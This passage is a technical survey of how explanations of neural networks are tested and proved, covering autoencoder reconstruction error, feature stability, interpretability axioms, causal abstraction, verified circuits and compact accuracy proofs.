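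To make a feature-level account sound, an analyst has to bound the error e and include it in every later step. The error can change the output score h₁ + 3h₂ by at most √10, or about 3.16, times the length of e. If that length is never more than 0.05, the real score is at most 1.86 and the proof works. If the length can be as large as 0.1, the real score could be 2.02, so the proof fails.

The reconstruction error also passes through later layers. If a layer can stretch the difference between two vectors by a factor of at most L, an error of length ε can grow to Lε. Each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it received, so if that result can change by as much as the vector does, L is 2. An error of 0.01 could then reach about 10 after ten layers and 10 million after thirty. Using a new autoencoder at each layer makes the bound worse, because each reconstruction adds its own error.

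Real errors usually grow far less, since an error rarely points in the worst direction at every layer. Zonotopes or linear bounds around ĥ can take advantage of this, but they also widen with depth. An analyst could instead include e in the state, which makes the account exact but as complicated as the original network.

The starting bound must hold for every state in the domain. An autoencoder is a small network, so a verifier can in principle bound the reconstruction error h − ĥ over a region. This is harder for a TopK autoencoder, because its reconstruction can jump when one feature replaces another in the top k.

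### How much the features leave out

Developers usually report the average error on recorded data, which can be misleadingly small. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that up to 99.9% of the variation in some models' activations lies along a single direction, because of a few extremely large values. In such a model, an autoencoder can explain nearly all the variation by reconstructing that direction alone. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models where they made this comparison, the unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

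Removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models tested.

Another common measure is how much of the model's predictive ability remains when ĥ replaces h. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses "loss recovered", where 100% means perfect reconstruction and 0% means replacing every activation with zero. A high score is easy to get because zeros damage the model's predictions so much. If the model's loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with zeros and is 2.5 with the autoencoder, the autoencoder scores 95%, although a rise from 2 to 2.5 is large for a language model.

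Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The researcher Neel Nanda agreed that the damage was substantial but replied that it is difficult to convert accurately into an equivalent reduction in computing power.

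### Features from different training runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they use different random seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 of them on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. Most features came back either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features fired less often, mostly responded to details such as punctuation or word fragments, and contributed little to the model's predictions. As a group, the unstable features covered similar regions of activation space in every run, so the autoencoders seemed to be dividing up the same information in different ways.

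The matching rule is lenient, since a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two matched features. If activation vectors pointed equally often in every direction and both features had a threshold of zero, one feature would be active and the other inactive on about a quarter of the vectors.

Delisle and Tan found that the features whose removal does the most damage can be the least stable. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Many of the 47 helped rebuild the dominant direction, which an autoencoder can do in endless ways. For example, it can produce the direction (1, 0) with one feature, or with two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), whose sideways parts cancel. Removing either of the two does damage because it leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. Across the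 whole dictionary, important features were slightly more stable, which fits the results of Gerasimov and colleagues. But an analyst who builds a small model from the top 50 features could be choosing the ones least likely to reappear in another run.

In the affected models, training without the main direction raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Among all features, the share stayed between 44% and 68%. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents another training method that improves agreement between runs.

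An abstraction can be sound without stable features, since an analyst can compute valid transitions for any set of labels. Stability matters when someone treats a feature as the model's own concept of, say, deception. A convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that it is the model's own concept, because probes and autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

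### Neurons instead of learned features

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several groups now dispute this. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts.

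*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

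In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still have several uses at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons chosen by their descriptions detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

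Critics question how far these results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how much the findings depend on the prompts researchers sample.

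If neurons are as readable as their advocates believe, an analyst could skip the autoencoder. Neurons are part of the network, so they don't change when an autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. As long as the analyst keeps all of them, their exact values determine their layer's output without any reconstruction error. Dropping the weak activations introduces an error, and so far researchers have measured its effect only as an average over sampled text. A claim that the network never does something would need a bound on that error for every input, and a description of each neuron that covers its rare functions as well as its main one.

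## Testing an explanation of a network on samples

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm a trained network has learned. Their explanation is often a short program with one step for each part of the network and readable variables in place of activation vectors. Sound bounds are infeasible to compute for most of the networks they care about, so they test the explanation on sampled inputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses α and γ to define four conditions, called axioms, for such tests.

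### The four axioms

Suppose a network T consists of parts T₁, T₂ and so on, and its explanation H has the same number of steps, H₁, H₂ and so on. T[1..i] is the first i parts run in order, and T[i+1..] is the remaining parts. The map αᵢ turns the activations after part i into the explanation's variables, and γᵢ turns those variables back into activations. α₀ translates the input x.

Each axiom requires an equation to hold with probability at least 1 − ε at every i, for inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution. Written out in full, prefix equivalence is

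Pr[αᵢ(T[1..i](x)) = H[1..i](α₀(x))] ≥ 1 − ε

The other three have the same form with a different equation inside the brackets.

| Axiom | Equation | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(T[1..i](x)) = H[1..i](α₀(x)) | Running the explanation from the input gives the variables that α reads from the network after part i |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(T[1..i](x)) = Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(T[1..i−1](x))) | One step of the explanation, started from the network's actual state, gives the right next variables |
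| Prefix replaceability | T(x) = T[i+1..](γᵢ(H[1..i](α₀(x)))) | Replacing the first i parts with the explanation leaves the output unchanged |
| Component replaceability | T(x) = T[i+1..](γᵢ(Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(T[1..i−1](x))))) | Replacing only part i leaves the output unchanged |

Here γ maps each label to a single representative vector, such as the average of many recorded vectors, rather than to the set of all states with that label. A replaceability test therefore checks only one point in each region.

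### Why good steps can combine badly

Component equivalence starts every step from the network's real state, so a mistake in one step can't affect the test of the next. When the whole explanation is run, each mistake carries forward. Palumbo and colleagues bound how often such a run can fail. If every step is right about the network's actual state, the whole run is right, so the run can fail only on inputs where at least one step fails. If each step fails on at most a share ε₀ of inputs, a run of the first i steps fails on at most a share i·ε₀.

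With 20 steps and a 5% error rate for each, this bound is 100%. If each step failed on a different 5% of the inputs, every input would have a failed step. If the failures were independent, all 20 steps would be right on only about 36% of inputs (0.95²⁰).

For replaceability, even this weak bound requires the strong assumptions that every part of the network is reversible and that γ exactly undoes α. Without them, a step can pass the test on its own but fail when it receives slightly wrong variables from the previous step.

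### A transformer that solves logic problems

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small two-block transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the network decides whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Each problem has ten clauses and at most five variables, so there are at most 32 assignments to try. The network answered 99.76% of test problems correctly.

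According to their explanation, the first block parses the input into clauses. In the second block, each of 34 hidden neurons activates on formulas that certain assignments satisfy, and the output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. The researchers wrote two versions of the neurons' rules. In the simpler version, a neuron is active if at least one of its assignments satisfies the formula. The other version uses small decision trees, which can also make a neuron inactive when some other assignment satisfies the formula.

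They tested the explanation on 80,000 formulas that they had not used to build it. The table gives the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals for two of the error rates.

| Explanation up to | Internal states differ | Output changes after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Clause parsing | 0.0037% | 4.2% |
| Hidden layer, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Hidden layer, simpler rules | 30.9% | 0.29% |

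The parsed clauses matched on every test formula when "x₀ or x₁" counted as the same clause as "x₁ or x₀". When the order also had to match, the error rate was 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable because it makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second block. But substituting the parsed clauses still changed about 4% of the network's answers. The substitution uses γ, which inserts one standard vector per clause and average vectors everywhere else, so the real vectors must contain something else that the later layers use.

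The hidden layer shows the opposite pattern, with poor agreement inside the network and good agreement at the output. A formula counts as a mismatch if the explanation is wrong about any of the 34 neurons. But the output depends only on whether at least one neuron is active, so an error about one neuron rarely matters if another is active.

This also helps explain why the simpler rules did better after substitution. An assignment can be written as five letters, T or F for each variable in order. In the published trees, neuron 36 is active when TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF does not, and neuron 150 is active in the reverse case. For formulas with exactly these two solutions, the trees switch off every neuron, and the explanation wrongly outputs "unsatisfiable". The simpler rules switch on both neuron 36 and neuron 150 for these formulas.

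The trees are therefore the better choice for monitoring the hidden neurons, and the simpler rules are better for predicting only the output. However, the simpler rules may describe how to solve the problem correctly better than they describe how this network fails, and a safety analyst usually cares most about the failures. A program that tries all 32 assignments is always right, so it disagrees with the network exactly when the network is wrong, which was 0.24% of the time in the original accuracy test. The simpler rules come close to being such a program, and they disagree with the network at most 0.29% of the time, which is close to the network's own error rate.

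The results after substitution also depend on a choice in γ. The researchers count a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5, but they set active neurons to 2 when substituting them. Without this boost, substitution changed up to 24.9% of answers with the trees and 13.5% with the simpler rules.

To show why the prefix axioms matter, Palumbo and colleagues replaced each parsed clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this damages almost 10% of formulas. The component-equivalence error of the last step stayed at 0.43%, because that test does not count mistakes from earlier steps. The prefix-equivalence error at that step rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Most of the damaged formulas still led to the right answer, so adding up the errors of each step would have overestimated the total error here.

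### How much a clean test run proves

The parsing step passed all 80,000 tests, but its error rate may not be zero. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound, find the p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean run of n samples would have been less than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n when n is large. For n = 80,000 it is 0.0000374, as Palumbo and colleagues report.

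At that rate, the step would fail about 37,400 times in a billion uses. An analyst would need about three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure per billion uses. If each failure could cause serious harm, 80,000 tests without a failure are weak evidence of safety.

The bound also requires the tests to be drawn independently from the inputs the network will receive in use, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps submitting one failing formula.

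The analyst must also fix the explanation and the number of tests in advance. If someone tries 20 faulty explanations, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of explanations corrects for this, and in this example raises the bound from about 3/n to about 6/n.

Deciding when to stop testing based on the results so far causes a similar problem. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers often check after 100, 500 or 1,000 tests and decide whether to continue, but the usual bounds are not valid if they stop as soon as the results look good. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks. The number of tests required depends heavily on the type of sequence. Certifying that one simplified digit classifier agreed with the original at least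 90% of the time took 1,141 tests with a basic sequence and 64 with one that adapts to the variation in the results.

### When two states count as the same

Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published explanation of a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113 (it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). According to this explanation, the network turns each number into sines and cosines at five frequencies, uses trigonometric identities to combine them into the sines and cosines of the sum, and picks the answer that fits these best.

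These values are continuous, so two of them are almost never exactly equal, and the researchers had to decide how close they must be to count as equal. They rounded the values after the first step to three decimal places. After the second step, they treated two states as the same if the rest of the network and the rest of the explanation gave the same results for both. With these choices, the explanation matched on every test and the error bound was 0.000335. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the bound for both equivalence axioms was 1.

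Both tests used the same network and the same explanation. Rounding is strict because ten numbers have to match at once, while the other rule ignores any difference that has no effect later. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring these differences makes the equivalence axioms less able to check what happens inside the network. The result of 0.000335 supports a claim about which answer the network will give, but not a claim that it computes these particular sines and cosines to one decimal place.

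A statistical bound is unnecessary for this network because it has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs. A bound of 0.000335 corresponds to about 8,940 tests without a mismatch, or 70% of the inputs. Testing the rest would take little effort, and if they matched too, the claim would hold for every input under the chosen definition of "the same", without a confidence level. Larger domains need proofs that cover many inputs at once.

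### Swapping activations between inputs

Another way to test an explanation is to change the network's internal state and check whether the output changes as predicted. For example, a network might take two pairs of letters and output "yes" if the letters match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. For AA BC the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. A natural explanation is that the network first classifies each pair as "same" or "different", then compares the two results.

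To test this, a researcher runs the network on DE FF and saves the activations that supposedly hold the judgment "different" for the first pair. The researcher then runs the network on AA BC and inserts those activations. If the explanation is right, the network now compares "different" with "different" and answers yes. This test, called an *interchange intervention*, gives stronger evidence than a probe, because a probe can read information that the network never uses.

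*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when an algorithm and a network respond to such changes in the same way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the exact version as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network's internal state. The map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables, as α does, and ω translates the change. The equation must hold for every allowed change. This requirement resembles global completeness, because the algorithm's variables alone must determine what happens next.

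Large networks rarely meet such a strict standard, so researchers usually aim for an approximate version, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. They report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of the language model Llama, defines even the exact version over a finite dataset of input pairs, so a perfect score supports a claim only about those pairs.

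An average also doesn't show where the failures are. If the accuracy is 95%, the failures might be spread evenly, or they might all involve one kind of request. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for groups of inputs within which every swap works.

The score also depends on how the researcher chooses the swaps. Asiaee removed half of the 512 neurons from one layer of a digit classifier, keeping those whose activations varied most. The reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Reports of the score should therefore include the rule for choosing swaps. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) describes a stricter definition by Beckers and Halpern, under which an abstraction has to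 work for every distribution of inputs, because an unlucky choice of distribution can hide a mismatch.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation by replacing activations that, according to the explanation, can be swapped without changing the network's behavior. In the letter example, the activations for the first pair should affect the answer only through the judgment "same" or "different". A researcher can therefore replace the activations for AA with those for GG, and the answer should stay the same. If it changes, the network uses something that the explanation leaves out. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks parentheses.

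Palumbo and colleagues argue that causal scrubbing and interchange interventions mostly compare outputs and can miss errors about internal states. In an example they take from Scheurer and others, the network computes 1/x at some step, while the explanation has x there. Causal scrubbing replaces the network's value with one from another input that has the same x. Since 1/x is then also the same, nothing changes and the explanation gets a perfect score. Interchange interventions can't detect the difference either. The four axioms can detect it if α and γ must be linear, because no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve 1/x. If α may be any function, it can compute 1/x, and the explanation passes all four axioms.

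A failed test can mislead as well. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers have to guess where a network stores each variable. If they guess wrong, they may miss an algorithm the network uses.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. In the network for the letter task, researchers found no set of neurons that held each judgment separately, but they found directions in activation space that did. They use an *alignment map* to rotate the activation vector, swap some of the rotated coordinates and rotate the vector back. A training procedure chooses the rotation that makes the results of the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

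Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
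- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the map can work like an enormous lookup table. It identifies the two inputs from their activations, computes the algorithm's answer after the swap, and inserts a vector that makes the network output that answer. The swap then succeeds every time, whatever the network normally does.

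Experiments suggest that the problem also arises in networks that can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". With a flexible non-linear map, the results of swaps in models with random weights agreed almost perfectly with an algorithm for this task, although these models can't perform it. With a linear map, agreement rose during training along with the model's accuracy but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

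Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still count such a map as an implementation of the algorithm, because it lets someone control the network in ways the algorithm predicts. However, they argue that a good explanation must also predict behavior on new inputs. For example, someone who understands "same" and "different" for shapes should be able to apply the idea to arrows, and an explanation of how they do it should also apply to arrows. In one experiment they cite, variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stored such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so.

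They add that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the necessary maps, even with flexible networks. On the paired-comparison task, that is true of only one of the three algorithms tried, for which accuracy stayed around 50%. For the other two, the non-linear maps were nearly perfect at every layer.

Sutter and colleagues agree that generalization is important. They describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data. Their learned maps worked on new sentences with names from the training data, but did poorly when every name was new. They advise using linear maps when there is good reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

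More tests can't solve this problem. A million successful swaps in a random network would bound the score tightly, but the score would still mostly measure the map. A useful control trains the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

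## Proving an explanation for every input in a stated domain

The modular-addition network's domain of 12,769 sums is small enough for a computer to try every input instead of a sample. Trying them all counts as a proof if the network always gives the same output for the same input. It also accounts for rounding errors if the run uses the same hardware and software as the deployed system.

Checking every input is feasible only when the domain is small enough. A computer can check all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, four-token sequences from a vocabulary of 64 tokens, but a language model has far too many possible prompts to check. For larger domains, researchers have proved explanations only near a few chosen inputs, fixed a short list of prompts in advance, or used the explanation itself to reduce the number of cases.

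### Circuits that hold near chosen images

A circuit is a subset of a network's components proposed as responsible for a behavior. To test a circuit, researchers usually set all the other components to fixed values such as zero, which they call patching, and check that the output barely changes. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to prove that the output barely changes for every input in a region.

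Their condition of *input robustness* compares the full network G with the circuit C, in which every other component is zero. For a region Z and a chosen tolerance δ, it requires

|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

For image classifiers, C(z) and G(z) are the scores for the correct class.

Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, so the verifier α,β-CROWN can bound the difference between their outputs in a single query. Bounding each output separately would ignore that both depend on the same input.

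The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through the components from the last layer to the first. It removes a component if the verifier proves that the condition still holds without it. The comparison method removes a component if the smaller circuit stays within the tolerance on the sample images themselves.

Each circuit had to explain three images, and Z contained every image that differed from one of the three by at most a small amount in each pixel. Each row of the table is an average over at least 100 circuits. The components are neurons for digits and image filters for the rest.

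| Images | Largest change per pixel | Components in network | Sampled circuit | Certified circuit | Sampled circuits that held throughout Z | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.01 | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.001 | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
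| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 0.005 | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 seconds |

All the certified circuits held throughout Z, which the search guarantees by never removing a component without a proof. The experiments showed that this robustness required only about one to three extra components on average. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a third of a second, but sampling was a weak test because it used only the three unaltered images. Trying some adversarial changes would probably have exposed many of the failures in far less computing time than a proof.

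The regions are tiny, since a change of 0.001 per pixel is almost invisible, and a proof about three photographs of a roundabout sign does not cover a fourth photograph. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05 to the digits, none of the sampled circuits held, and the certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, which is too many to explain much.

The results also depend on what counts as agreement. On the digits, the correct class's score could differ by up to 2 points, so a circuit could meet the condition and still pick a different class. When the condition instead required preserving half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits held. They averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits.

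### Letting the other components vary

Setting a component to zero may put the network in a state that no input produces. *Patching robustness* instead lets the components outside the circuit take any values that some input in Z would give them. The circuit runs on a fixed image x, and its output must stay within δ of G(x) for all of those values.

Suppose a network's output is a + b and the proposed circuit contains only a. If b always lies between 4 and 4.3 in the region, setting it to zero changes the output by at least 4, so a search with a tolerance of 0.5 has to keep b. But replacing b's value with any other value from the region changes the output by at most 0.3, which is within the tolerance, so a search based on patching robustness can drop b.

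Hadad and colleagues check this condition by again joining two copies of the network, but with separate inputs. The full network runs on any z in Z and passes the values of its non-circuit components to the circuit, which runs on x. Circuits found by setting components to zero met the condition in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset, and those found by using average values met it in 33% to 63%. The certified circuits for digits had 17 neurons, compared with 20 for the zero-patched ones. On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, and the percentages exclude the 31% of cases in which the check ran out of time.

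Removing components one at a time can also stop too early. For example, if a network computes p − q + s, and p, q and s all equal x for inputs between 0 and 1, the output is x. Removing any single component changes the output, but removing p and q together does not, so the search keeps all three even though s alone is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This property holds if both kinds of robustness are certified together, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of component values from different inputs is itself possible. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed, though a different and smaller circuit may exist.

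### Nearly exact circuits in a language model

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, worked with a language model the size of GPT-2 small and two simple tasks. One was to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation, and the other was to choose between a square and a curly bracket. Somani wanted to prove four properties of a circuit:

| Property | What must be true |
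|---|---|
| Equivalence | On every prompt in the domain, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program |
| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same choice |
| Edge necessity | Removing any connection in the circuit changes the choice on at least one prompt |
| Robustness | The choice survives every small change to the circuit's final activation vector |

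All four properties concern only the choice between the two candidate tokens, so a circuit can have them even if it gives some third token the highest score.

In a model with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task, Somani proved all four for circuits with three and six connections. In the larger model, ordinary circuit discovery repeatedly fell just short. Somani selected circuits using one set of prompts and tested them once on new prompts. After each round, Somani added the test prompts to the set used to select the next circuits.

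| Prompts used for selection | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The last bracket circuit was exact only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. Its perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% at 95% confidence. The 17-connection quote circuit was much smaller but failed on one prompt.

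An explanation that holds for 255 of 256 inputs still fails as a universal claim. Repairing the bracket circuit removed most of the simplification that made it useful. Both tasks require the model to find the opening symbol and copy its type, so the difference between them seems to be how widely the model spreads each computation.

### Proving a circuit by rebuilding it

Somani then stopped looking for a circuit that would work on new prompts and limited the stated domain to the 1,280 prompts from the last round, half with single quotation marks and half with double.

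Somani also changed the model to avoid operations that make transformers hard to verify. It had been trained with leaky ReLUs and with sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that doesn't use exponentials. Further training made it possible to remove all 25 normalization steps, and removing them raised the model's loss on ordinary text by only 0.0087. Somani replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose which tokens to attend to based on the tokens' identity and position.

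For a fixed prompt, such a program always selects the same tokens, and each leaky ReLU has a known sign. The circuit then reduces to a linear formula that a computer can evaluate in exact fractions. Only one of the two programs was needed. The final circuit has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first layer's neurons, from those neurons to the program, and from the program to the output scores.

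Checking all four properties took 67 seconds. Equivalence and invariance held on all 1,280 prompts, and removing any of the three connections changed the choice on 640 of them. The proof establishes these results by enumeration in exact arithmetic. Robustness also covers infinitely many activation vectors around each prompt's own.

To derive the size of a safe change, let *r* be the circuit's final vector. The score of token *t* is u_t · r + b_t, where the vector u_t and the number b_t are fixed. If the circuit chooses *y* over *t*, its lead is

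m = (u_y − u_t) · r + b_y − b_t

Now add a vector η to *r*, with no entry larger than ε in size. The lead changes by (u_y − u_t) · η. Each entry of η can lower the lead by at most ε times the size of the matching entry of u_y − u_t, so the total loss is at most ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the entries. An η whose entries all have size ε and the worst possible signs reaches this limit. The choice is therefore safe for every change smaller than

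ρ = m / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

For example, if u_y − u_t is (3, −1) and the lead is 0.2, then ρ is 0.2/4 = 0.05. The change (−0.05, 0.05) lowers the lead by 0.2 and produces a tie.

Across the 1,280 prompts, ρ ranged from 0.015 to 0.036, always above the required 0.01. But this radius applies to the final vector, not the text. Changing one word of a prompt could move the vector much further than 0.01, so the result doesn't extend to any prompt outside the list.

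### The gap between the modified model and the original

The proof holds for a circuit in Somani's rebuilt model. It doesn't show that the original attention heads work like the program, or that the model had a three-connection circuit before the replacement.

That earlier model had a second way to do the task. With both of the original heads switched off, it still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98.1%). Switching off the whole circuit Somani selected reduced the number of correct answers to 710, so the second method seems to use some of the circuit's other components.

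When Somani first retrained the whole model around the programs, it learned to answer every prompt correctly using the backup route. Removing both programs changed none of its choices. A proof about the programs would have been valid even though the model's answers didn't depend on them.

Somani therefore trained only the weights through which the programs read and write activations. Those weights have no effect when the programs are off, so the model then behaves exactly as it did before this training and makes the same 1,256 correct choices. The training can't have created a new bypass, but the old one remains.

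A safety claim that a model never produces a dangerous output has to cover every route to that output. If the claim is based on a circuit that never produces the output, the model might still produce it by another route. Switching off a circuit that does produce the output might not stop the model from producing it either.

A solver also found that the circuit fails on a short synthetic input outside the 1,280 prompts. The circuit therefore doesn't implement a general rule for closing quotations, and the claim is false without the words "on these 1,280 prompts".

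A developer could close part of the gap by deploying the modified model. The full modified model also chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts, which establishes that its choices are correct for that list on that machine. It predicts text slightly less well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 25.6, compared with 24.7 before the programs were inserted. To apply the proof to the original model instead, someone would have to bound the difference between the two models. Running the original on the same prompts could show that it makes the same choices, but not that it makes them in the same way.

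Somani also left the model unchanged and trained a small ReLU network to imitate a circuit, then used a solver to compare proposed programs with the imitation. One program for quotation marks matched every example used to fit it, but the solver found a three-symbol input on which it was wrong. For brackets, the solver proved that a program matched the imitation on its whole domain. Extending that result to the circuit also requires a complete check that the imitation matches the circuit.

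### Turning an explanation into an accuracy bound

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) began a line of work that uses an explanation of a network to prove how accurate it is, without changing the network. They trained 151 small transformers from different random seeds, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences.

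The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. A number 10 higher than another therefore gets more than 200,000 times as much attention, and the output is almost a pure copy of it.

A compact proof consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the amount of computation in that run.

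The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on their mixtures. To cover the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10, the proof only needs to check sequences such as 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10, which keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number. This reduces the number of cases from about 64⁴ to a small multiple of 64³.

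Proofs that are shorter still cannot check every combination of three numbers, so they bound parts of the network separately and combine the worst cases. This loses information about how the parts are connected. To recover some of this information, Gross and colleagues group terms that depend on the same variable, moving that variable's average effect from one part to the other.

They tried 102 proof strategies: the two longer proofs and 100 combinations of shortcuts. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

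| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts separately, grouping shared terms | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without grouping | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output, with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

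The 95.3% bound allows errors on about 790,000 sequences, although the average network makes only about 13,000 errors. The bound supports the claim that the network is wrong on at most 5% of inputs, but not the claim that it is never wrong.

With this method, a mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee. The proof assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation only lowers the bound.

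### Understanding and proof length

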